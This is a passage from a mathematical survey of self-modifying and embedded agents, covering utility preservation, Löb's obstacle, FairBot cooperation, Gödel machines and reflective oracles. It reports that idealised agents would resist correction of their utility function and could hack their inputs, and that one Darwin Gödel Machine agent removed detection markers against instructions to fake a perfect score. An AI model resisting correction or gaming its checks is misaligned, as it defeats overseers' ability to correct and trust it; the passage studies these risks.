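*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned the argument into a theorem. The paper's agent acts in steps, like AIXI. At each step it chooses both an action in the world and the policy (a complete rule for picking actions) it will follow at the next step. Its utility function gives every step a score between 0 and 1. A point gained $n$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^n$ points today, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, an agent that scores 1 at every step forever gets $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, the highest possible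 total.

Whether this agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. In an example from the paper, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. It discovers that the interface also accepts a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. It gives the command to change its utility function, because every future then gets the maximum score. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions whatever it changes. It sees no difference between giving the command and not giving it, so it might wreck itself by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts what its changed self would do and judges the result by its present utility function. It leaves its utility function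 alone because its changed self would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

The theorem is about the realistic agent. Let $Q(h, a)$ be the expected discounted utility of taking action $a$ after history $h$, according to the agent's original utility function and taking into account which policies will be in charge later. If the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by this measure, then at every step $t$ the policy $\pi_t$ that is then in charge satisfies

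$$Q(h_t, \pi_t(h_t)) = Q(h_t, \pi_1(h_t))$$

for every history $h_t$ that the agent's own choices can lead to. In other words, the later policy does exactly as well by the original goal as the original policy would have done.

To see why, suppose the agent picks a successor that would do worse than $\pi_1$ after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so the successor has a lower expected value than $\pi_1$. But the agent could have taken the same action in the world and kept $\pi_1$, so its choice was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to each later successor.

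Besides perfect optimization, the theorem requires the agent to know which of its actions modify it and how. The utility function must not reward or punish modifications themselves, and the modifications must not directly affect what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". Their proof that the hedonistic and ignorant designs can perform arbitrarily badly is more informative, because a designer who forgot about self-modification could easily build either.

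Designers sometimes want an agent's goal to change. If they specified the utility function badly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned about human values, the agent will prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with its inputs, as some AIXI agents would. The chess agent might keep its utility function and hack the chess program to report a win.

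The model also leaves out the most obvious reason a real system would rewrite itself, which is to think faster or better. A perfect optimizer has unlimited computation, so it gains nothing by making itself more efficient.

### What small errors can do

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep this model but make the agent slightly imperfect. They define four kinds of imperfect agent and work out how much of the achievable future utility each could be losing at step $t$ in the worst case. The last column of the table applies their formulas to an error $\epsilon$ of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9.

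| Agent | Imperfection | Worst-case loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-optimizer | Its choices can fall short of the best expected discounted utility by up to $\epsilon$ | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 on |
| $\epsilon$-misaligned | Its utility function is off by up to $\epsilon$ at each step | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.20 at any step |
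| $\epsilon$-ignorant | Its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to $\epsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 1.65 at any step |
| Impatient | Its discount factor $\gamma$ is lower than the correct one, $\gamma^*$ | about $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^k - 1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^k = \frac{1}{2}$ | 0.84 at any step, if $\gamma^*$ is 0.91 |

The maximum loss is 10, or about 11.1 for the impatient agent, because its losses are discounted at the correct factor of 0.91.

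The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents all optimize perfectly, but for slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discounting. By their own standards they are the perfect optimizers of the 2016 theorem, so they preserve their mistakes without adding to them. For example, suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, but a misaligned agent values both at 0.99. It may take the worse action every time, losing 0.02 per step, or 0.20 in total after discounting. The loss is no larger at step 1,000 than at step 1.

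The $\epsilon$-optimizer has the right goal and the right beliefs but doesn't always pick the best action. At step 1, a loss of $\delta$ that begins at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 at step 1 will therefore tolerate a loss of $0.01/0.9^{t-1}$ that begins at step $t$. The tolerated loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps, from 0.01 to roughly 0.10 at step 23, 1.0 at step 45 and 9.4 at step 66. At step 67 it reaches the maximum of 10.

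Tětek and colleagues show that such a collapse can happen in their model. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Each policy takes one action and hands over to the next policy. The first 66 policies take the action worth 1, and every later policy takes the action worth 0. Measured from step 1, the loss is $0.9^{66} \times 10$, or about 0.0096, which is within the agent's tolerance. Measured from step 67, the loss is everything the agent could still have gained.

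A fixed program that came within 0.01 of the best in every situation could not fail like this, because it would still have to be within 0.01 of the best at step 67. The first policy in the chain meets this standard in every situation, but it is no longer in charge at step 67. The standard loosens along the chain because each policy accepts a loss about 11% larger than its predecessor did.

The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe. The agent could adopt a successor that fails completely after an observation that has probability 0.001. At a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers its expected utility by at most $0.001 \times 9 = 0.009$, which is again within its tolerance. If that observation occurs, however, the successor fails at step 2.

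These are worst cases for an agent that can turn itself into almost anything at any step, with nobody to correct it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this way, and they leave open what happens if errors are random and large ones are rare. The speed of deterioration also depends heavily on the discount factor. If it is 0.99, the bound doesn't reach its maximum, which is then 100, until step 918. If the designers care as little about the distant future as the agent does, they have lost only 0.01 by their own standards. The result matters if they care about the long run and discounted the future only to make the agent's planning manageable.

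The model does not explain why an agent would make errors, or whether it would make them when choosing a successor. An agent might take more care over a change to its own code than over an ordinary action. Still, the result shows that the 2016 theorem does not extend in general to almost perfect optimizers, however small their errors.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

An agent that cannot foresee everything its successor will do might ask for a proof that the successor is safe. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove the action safe in some proof system $T$, such as Peano arithmetic with added axioms about the world. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. The agent can prove from the successor's code that the successor will take an action only if $T$ proves the action safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will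 be safe, the agent also needs to prove that any action $T$ proves safe is actually safe.

Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that stands in the way. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the claim that $T$ has a proof of the sentence $\varphi$. As Levine (2026) states it in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, the theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

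where $T \vdash \varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. So $T$ can prove "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ outright. If $T$ could prove this for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including $0 = 1$.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates how odd Löb's theorem is with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If our proof system could prove the plausible claim that if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true, Löb's theorem would give us a proof of the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis were false, the system would then have proved a false statement.

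The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$, built so that $T$ proves it equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ also proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Since $T$ can check its own proofs, it also proves "$T$ proves $\psi$", and therefore proves $\varphi$. By the theorem's assumption, $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", so $\varphi$ follows. This reasoning can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". That is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$, and hence $\varphi$.

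The agent can therefore vouch for a successor's action only if it could have proved that action safe by itself. It would have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a better thinker. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The agent can avoid it by giving the successor a weaker proof system, one that its own system can prove sound. But the successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system, so the agents become worse at mathematics with each generation.

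The obstacle comes from requiring the agent to prove that its successor can be trusted. Mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic without having proved it sound from its own axioms, and an agent that settled for strong evidence could trust its successor in the same way. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them over time, comes to trust its own later probabilities.

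### Proofs of limited length

A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, and this limit makes self-trust provable one case at a time. For any particular sentence $\varphi$ and limit of $k$ symbols, $T$ proves "if $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, then $\varphi$". There are finitely many texts of at most $k$ symbols, so a proof in $T$ can in principle cover them all. If one of them is a proof of $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$, and therefore the "if" statement. If none of them is, $T$ proves that there is no such proof, and the "if" statement follows trivially.

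The agent could therefore establish that its successor's short proofs are trustworthy. But the number of texts to check grows exponentially with $k$, so an agent that checked them all would need far more computing power than the successor it was approving. This is again the easy case, in which an agent can simulate its successor because it is bigger.

There may be ways to do it that take less computation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses the closely related question of how long a proof must be to show that a system contains no contradiction derivable in $n$ symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the number of symbols needed is at least some fixed positive power of $n$. It is not known whether about $n$ symbols would be enough.

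The agent might instead look for a single proof that covers every length at once. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem limits what such a proof could achieve. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a length limit that grows fast enough with $k$. If

$$T \vdash \forall k\, \big(\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \to p(k)\big)$$

where $\Box_{f(k)}$ means "has a proof of at most $f(k)$ symbols", then there is a threshold $\hat{k}$ such that

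$$T \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\, p(k)$$

So even when every proof has a length limit, $T$ can prove the general claim "if this statement has a proof within the limit, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway once $k$ is large.

Critch developed the theorem to study cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In his version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But suppose both players run a program Critch calls FairBot, which can read the other player's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the other will cooperate with it.

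Two FairBots cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other and one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw try the problem without hints got it wrong at first. Let $p(k)$ be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If $p(k)$ has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes $p(k)$ true. This implication is provable in $T$ from the programs' code, and bounded Löb then supplies such a proof.

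The theorem that keeps an agent from trusting its successor thus lets two FairBots trust each other. FairBot cooperates because it has found the proof, so the proof makes its own conclusion true, whereas a proof that a bridge will hold has no effect on whether it does.

Critch's argument relied on assumptions about how efficiently a system can reason about its own proofs. One, as he and two co-authors later stated it, was that checking a proof of length $\ell$ inside the system takes a further proof whose length is proportional to $\ell$. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem for a specific version of Peano arithmetic. They proved that the length of the further proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in $\ell$. This bound is much weaker than a proportional one, but it is enough because the argument only needs to check proofs that are very short compared with $k$.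 The whole theory is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and is about 159,000 lines long, most of them written by AI agents.

A limit on proof length can make it hard for one program to predict that another will fail to find a proof. For example, a program might cooperate if it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that it will defect, and otherwise defect. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So in a sound system it finds none and defects, but no proof that it defects fits within $k$ symbols. Proving that a search has failed can take a longer proof than the search allowed. An agent would face the same difficulty if its successor went ahead with a plan unless the successor found a proof of danger, because the agent would need to know what the successor would fail to prove.

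No one knows how large $k$ must be for two FairBots to cooperate. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem. Until someone solves it, we can't use the theorem to determine whether two actual programs with a given amount of memory would cooperate.

### Replacing proofs with tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that improves itself by proof. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If its axioms about its hardware and surroundings are true, every rewrite is an improvement by its original goal, which is the kind of guarantee the $\epsilon$-optimizer lacks.

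A machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement must leave its code alone whenever it can't find a proof, and useful changes to a complicated program seldom come with one. A programmer who speeds up a web browser, for example, doesn't prove that the new version will be better over its whole future. If a rewrite leaves the next version free to rewrite itself, the machine must also show that the next version's proofs are trustworthy, and so can run into the Löbian obstacle.

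The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, tests changes to an agent's code instead of requiring proof that they help. It starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Versions that score poorly can stay, because a later improvement may build on them. The language model never changes. Over one run, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

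Later in 2025, Schmidhuber and others presented the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They had found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do, so their system chooses which agents to modify based on how well those agents' descendants have done. They reported better results than the Darwin Gödel Machine's with less computing time.

Both systems improved in practice, which no proof-based Gödel machine has done on comparable tasks, but they gave up the guarantee that a proof would provide for the program's whole future, given the axioms. A change that raises the test score may still do harm outside the tested tasks. The tests do provide a safeguard that the chain of 67 policies lacked. The system measures every generation against the same tasks, without discounting, and the agents cannot rewrite the rule that selects them, so the scores would show if an agent got steadily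 worse at those tasks.

The safeguard's reliability depends on the quality of the test. Zhang and colleagues also tried to use their system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. They detected false claims using special markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, without solving the underlying problem.

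## Bayesian agents that must predict one another

An agent that designs its own successor has to predict something at least as complicated as itself. Two equally capable agents in the same world have the same problem, because the best choice for each depends on what the other will do. Two FairBots solve it by reading each other's code. Agents that can't do that have to learn from each other's behaviour, and a Bayesian agent can only learn what its prior allows for.

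### The grain of truth

Game theorists often predict that players will end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. It isn't obvious how players who don't know each other's strategies would reach one. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed how they could in games that repeat forever. In their model, each player knows its own payoffs, starts with a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it by Bayes' theorem and maximizes expected utility. For two players, the crucial condition is that each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other player's actual strategy. If this holds, the players eventually predict future play accurately and come as close as you like to playing a Nash equilibrium.

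A grain of truth is enough for prediction. Suppose player 1 gives a prior probability of 1/1,024 to the strategy "always play heads", and player 2 is using that strategy. The probability player 1 assigns to the whole sequence of moves it has seen can never fall below 1/1,024, because that strategy alone contributes 1/1,024. Each round in which player 1 gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less cuts the sequence's probability at least in half, so there can be at most ten such rounds. Once both players predict accurately, each is making a nearly best response to the other's actual play, as an approximate equilibrium requires.

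*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The players consider only strategies that cooperate until a set round (which may be "never") or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever prior a player has over this list, its best response is also on the list. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks the condition. A player who defected first may now do best to return to cooperating, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy on the list defects first and then cooperates again.

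Sandroni (2000) showed that a more general form of the condition, called absolute continuity, excludes no observable behaviour that is consistent with equilibrium in the long run. The difficulty is instead in finding a large set of strategies over which players can hold priors that satisfy the condition.

### Matching pennies and the impossibility results

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

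Suppose the players care only about the present round and never randomize. If both had a grain of truth, meaning that each gave the other's actual strategy a positive prior probability, each would eventually predict the other's next move correctly. Player 1 would then match player 2's move while player 2 avoided player 1's, which cannot both happen in the same round. So at least one player gave the other's strategy a prior probability of zero.

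Adding the missing strategy to that player's prior changes the player's beliefs and perhaps its best strategy, which the other player's prior may now leave out. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe how each addition can make another necessary. The set of strategies has to be a fixed point, which means it must already contain the best responses of players who hold priors over it. Including every possible strategy won't work, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. The computable strategies are countable, but the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable. Leike and his co-authors wrote in 2016 that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

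John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the problem goes deeper than a poor choice of strategies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four conditions that no set of strategies can satisfy together:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set also contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
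- **Purity:** every randomizing strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart in the set, which makes only moves that the original makes with more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player has a nearly best response in the set.

The result applies to repeated games that meet two conditions. No move is always at least as good as the alternatives, and a player can guarantee less with a single fixed move than by knowing a hostile opponent's strategy and responding to it. Matching pennies qualifies because no fixed move guarantees a win, while a player who knows the opponent's strategy can win at least half the time.

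The conflict in matching pennies arises roughly as follows. Consistency requires the set to contain a nearly best strategy for player 1. Purity requires it to also contain a deterministic counterpart of that strategy, which should do nearly as well because a nearly best strategy can't often make bad moves. Symmetry requires it to contain an opponent that works out the counterpart's next move and plays to beat it, so the counterpart loses every round. But learnability means that player 1 learns to predict this opponent, and should then win almost every round.

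Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. They add a tiny random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each player's rewards in matching pennies. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and the random amounts make the probability of an exact tie zero. The players therefore don't randomize, so by the argument above they can't both predict each other and respond rationally. With probability 1, they neither learn to predict each other nor converge to equilibrium.

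AIXI has the same problem when it must predict another AIXI. Its hypotheses include every lower semicomputable environment, but its own way of choosing actions is not lower semicomputable. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, a world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside the first one's hypotheses. Realizability fails, and the guarantee that AIXI's predictions will converge to the truth no longer applies. A universe with an AIXI in it would not be computable, so Leike's argument that our universe is probably computable doesn't help. Giving AIXI a halting oracle and letting it consider worlds that use one doesn't help either, because the new agent would need a stronger oracle than those worlds use and would again be outside its own hypotheses.

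### An oracle that answers questions about itself

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to stop this escalation using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can use randomness and consult the same device. Each question is whether a program $T$, given an input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than a number $p$.

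The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability of a 1 is above $p$, and "no" if the probability of a 0 is above $1-p$. Otherwise it may give either answer or choose at random. For example, suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer "yes" when $p$ is below 0.5 and "no" when $p$ is above 0.7, but either answer is allowed in between. In the stricter version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle must have a single cut-off, such as 0.6, and answer "yes" below it and "no" above it. It then treats $T$ as a program that always finishes and outputs 1 with probability 0.6.

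This freedom to randomize deals with the usual argument against machines that predict themselves. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always said "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always said "no", the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the borderline case in which the oracle may randomize, so there is no contradiction. No other probability works. For example, if the oracle said "yes" 30% of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would have had to say "yes" every time.

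A fixed-point theorem is used to prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently, as one was in John Nash's proof that equilibria exist. Reflective oracles are weaker than halting oracles, which follows from a proof by Leike and colleagues that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. If every reflective oracle could decide the halting problem, a program could use this limit-computable oracle to calculate the oracle's answer about the program itself, and then reliably do the opposite.

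A Bayesian agent can use a reflective oracle to choose its actions. Suppose it has two actions, $a$ and $b$, with expected values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + V(a) - V(b)\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If $a$ is worth 0.7 and $b$ is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says "yes" and the agent takes $a$. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may say anything, and either choice is optimal. An ordinary program that estimated the two values more and more accurately could get stuck on a tie, because no finite accuracy proves that two numbers are equal.

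The agent is therefore a program with access to a reflective oracle. If its hypotheses cover all such programs, they also cover agents like itself. An AIXI built this way, called reflective AIXI, can consider worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs.

### What the 2016 and 2024 papers prove

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the set. In their 2024 paper, Wyeth and colleagues call that work the first solution to the grain-of-truth problem, but say it did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version. Two of the paper's four authors also wrote the earlier one. The earlier convergence proof was for players who don't know the game and who explore at random, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and simply maximize expected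 utility.

To fill the gap, Wyeth and colleagues needed a single strategy $\zeta$ in the set that could represent a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. For every strategy $\pi$ in the set, there has to be a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$\zeta(\text{moves}) \ge c\,\pi(\text{moves})$$

for every sequence of moves. An ordinary weighted average does this, but weights like those in Solomonoff's theory may add up to less than 1. The average then isn't a proper strategy, and scaling it up requires dividing by a number that the agent can only approximate from below. Wyeth and colleagues instead wrote a program that knows its own code and asks the oracle for its own completed probabilities, which it uses for the division.

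They then proved that if Bayesian players hold these beliefs in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game, play almost certainly comes to resemble an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, however small $\varepsilon$ is. In such an equilibrium, each player's expected utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could get if it knew the others' strategies. In matching pennies, players who heavily discount the future end up randomly choosing heads and tails about equally often, even though Bayesian decision theory does not require them to randomize.

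Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the set of strategies violates purity. One strategy in the set consults the oracle at step $t$ about program number $t$ on a list of all programs, and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic program on the list disagrees with this strategy at the step matching its number, so the strategy has no deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's argument fails because it needs arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards, and there are only countably many possible reward rules. The oracle can also make the values of heads and tails exactly equal by adjusting how it completes programs that never finish.

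Players who don't know the game need a different method. A Bayesian that thinks a door might lead to disaster may never open it, so it never finds out if it is wrong. Thompson sampling avoids this by having the agent pick an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follow the best policy for that environment for a while, and then pick again. Both papers prove that, with such strategies, the probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1 in any computable game. This holds even if the game doesn't repeat and the players don't know at the start that there are any others.

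This guarantee compares each player's performance with the best it could still achieve from its present position. If the door does lead to disaster, even a player who has gone through it and can no longer earn anything counts as playing optimally.

The strategies are limit-computable, so a program can approximate them, but this is far from a usable algorithm. The 2016 construction builds the oracle by filling in a table of answers to the first $k$ questions, each to an accuracy of about $2^{-k}$, and checking that the table is consistent with what the programs do in $k$ steps. It then tries to extend the table. For $k = 10$ there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables. The search may not have to visit them all, but there is no way to tell when an answer is final. A program that stopped after a billion steps and acted on its current table would follow a different strategy, which the theorems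 don't cover.

### Agents that also predict themselves

AIXI predicts its environment but plans its own actions by considering every possible future, which is very expensive. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions as well. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h, a)$$

where $Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$ is the expected reward of taking action $a$ after history $h$ if the environment behaves as the mixture $\xi$ predicts and the agent later acts as the mixture $\zeta$ predicts. Each choice improves slightly on what the agent would have expected itself to do. As these choices accumulate in its history, the agent learns to expect further improvements from itself.

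Catt and colleagues showed in 2023 that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. They did not prove this for any particular set of policies, but Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues have since used reflective oracles to construct suitable sets. Another is that taking an arbitrary action, instead of acting as predicted, must not make the agent expect to fall much further short of the best possible result. No one has shown that any set of policies and environments satisfies this condition, and Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. They can drop this condition if the agent also plans explicitly, looking further ahead as time passes.

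Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead consider "universes", which are programs that generate both the agent's actions and its observations. Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about what a similar agent will do.

This matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a possible copy. Suppose the payoffs are again Critch's (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player will make the same move it does, and a 20% chance that the other player is choosing by coin toss. Before deciding, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect, whichever of these is true. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, for an expected payoff of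 1.8. If it defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.1, for an expected payoff of 1.2. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent that put the chance of the other player cooperating at 50% whatever it did itself would expect 1.0 from cooperating and 2.0 from defecting, so it would defect.

The cooperation depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory considers only what an action brings about, so it recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential theory partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because today's AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. Someone who rejects evidential decision theory can accept all their proofs and still think the agent should defect.

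They prove that these agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium" if they have a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the agents are. Those beliefs become accurate about what actually happens, but they may stay wrong about actions the agent never takes. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

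Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a Solomonoff prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe in which two agents share code has a shorter description than one that specifies them separately. However, the amount of information could be tiny, and in the example above the agent cooperates only if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to make the same move. The contributions they list are definitions and proofs, so whether trained systems would behave this way remains open.

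### One oracle for everyone

All the results for ideal agents that face other ideal agents require the agents to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers wherever the rules allow more than one.

Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road can crash if they use different reflective oracles. Both run a program that asks the driver's oracle whether the program itself will output "left" with probability greater than 1/2, and that keeps left if the answer is "yes" and right if it is "no". One reflective oracle can always answer "yes" and another can always answer "no", because each answer is consistent with what the program then does. If one driver has the first oracle and the other has the second, each is certain that the other will keep to the same side as itself,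 and they crash. They pass safely if they use the same oracle, but assuming a shared oracle assumes part of the coordination that the theory was supposed to explain.

Drivers who met repeatedly could learn from their mistakes, since "always keep right" is a computable strategy and every reflective oracle gives access to all computable strategies. But a strategy that depends on one oracle may not be computable with another, and a player whose hypotheses leave out its opponent's strategy no longer has a grain of truth.

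Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model of people from the same culture, or of parts of a single mind. A shared oracle is also a natural assumption when an agent predicts itself. By the same reasoning, two copies of an AI system might share an approximation to an oracle, but there is no evident reason why systems from different developers would.

Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, which answers questions about a single universal mixture of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign made-up outputs to programs that never finish. But agents that use it must share a prior as well as the oracle, and they can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, which rules out planning over an infinite future.

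An agent with a reflective oracle can learn to predict any opponent that is an ordinary program, even if the opponent has no access to the oracle. This covers every real opponent. But real agents are also ordinary programs, so they can't have such an oracle, because no program can compute its exact answers.

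## Learning when the real world is outside the agent's hypotheses

Without an oracle, an agent that is part of its world has to learn without an exact model of that world, since a model of the whole world would have to include itself. Demski and Garrabrant note that a compressed description could avoid this problem, because the true physics and the initial state of the universe might fit into a small memory. But the agent could not work out most of what the description implies, just as a physicist can have the right equations for a fluid and be unable to solve them.

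The world may also react to the agent's model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of a road that is still under construction. If the builders see the map and build the road to contradict it, no map can be right, however detailed it is.

### What prior weight guarantees

Let $\mu$ be one of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses, with prior weight $w(\mu)$, and let $\xi$ be the mixture of all of them. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of these is $w(\mu)\,\mu$. So for any observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

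$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \le -\log_2 \mu(x_1 \dots x_n) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The negative logarithm measures prediction error. A forecaster loses one bit for giving a probability of 1/2 to what happens, and two bits for giving it 1/4. The second line therefore means that the agent's total loss never exceeds that of $\mu$ by more than $\log_2(1/w(\mu))$ bits, however long it runs. With a prior weight of 1/1,024 the limit is 10 bits, which is why the player in the "always play heads" example could be wrong in at most ten rounds. If $\mu$ is the true environment, no forecaster has a lower expected loss than $\mu$. The agent's total expected excess loss is then finite even over an infinite future, and its predictions converge to the truth.

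The derivation does not require $\mu$ to be true, so without realizability the agent still does almost as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be poor. Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent's beliefs can also oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes can be wrong.

### A coin that fits no hypothesis

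Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.9. It gives each a prior probability of 1/2. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. For a coin with true probability $p$ and hypothesis $q$, this is

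$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is the average number of bits per toss that a forecaster who uses $q$ loses to one who uses $p$. Here it is about 0.12 for the hypothesis 0.4 and 0.45 for the hypothesis 0.9, so the agent comes to believe 0.4. If 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads, its odds in favour of 0.4 are already about 10 billion to 1.

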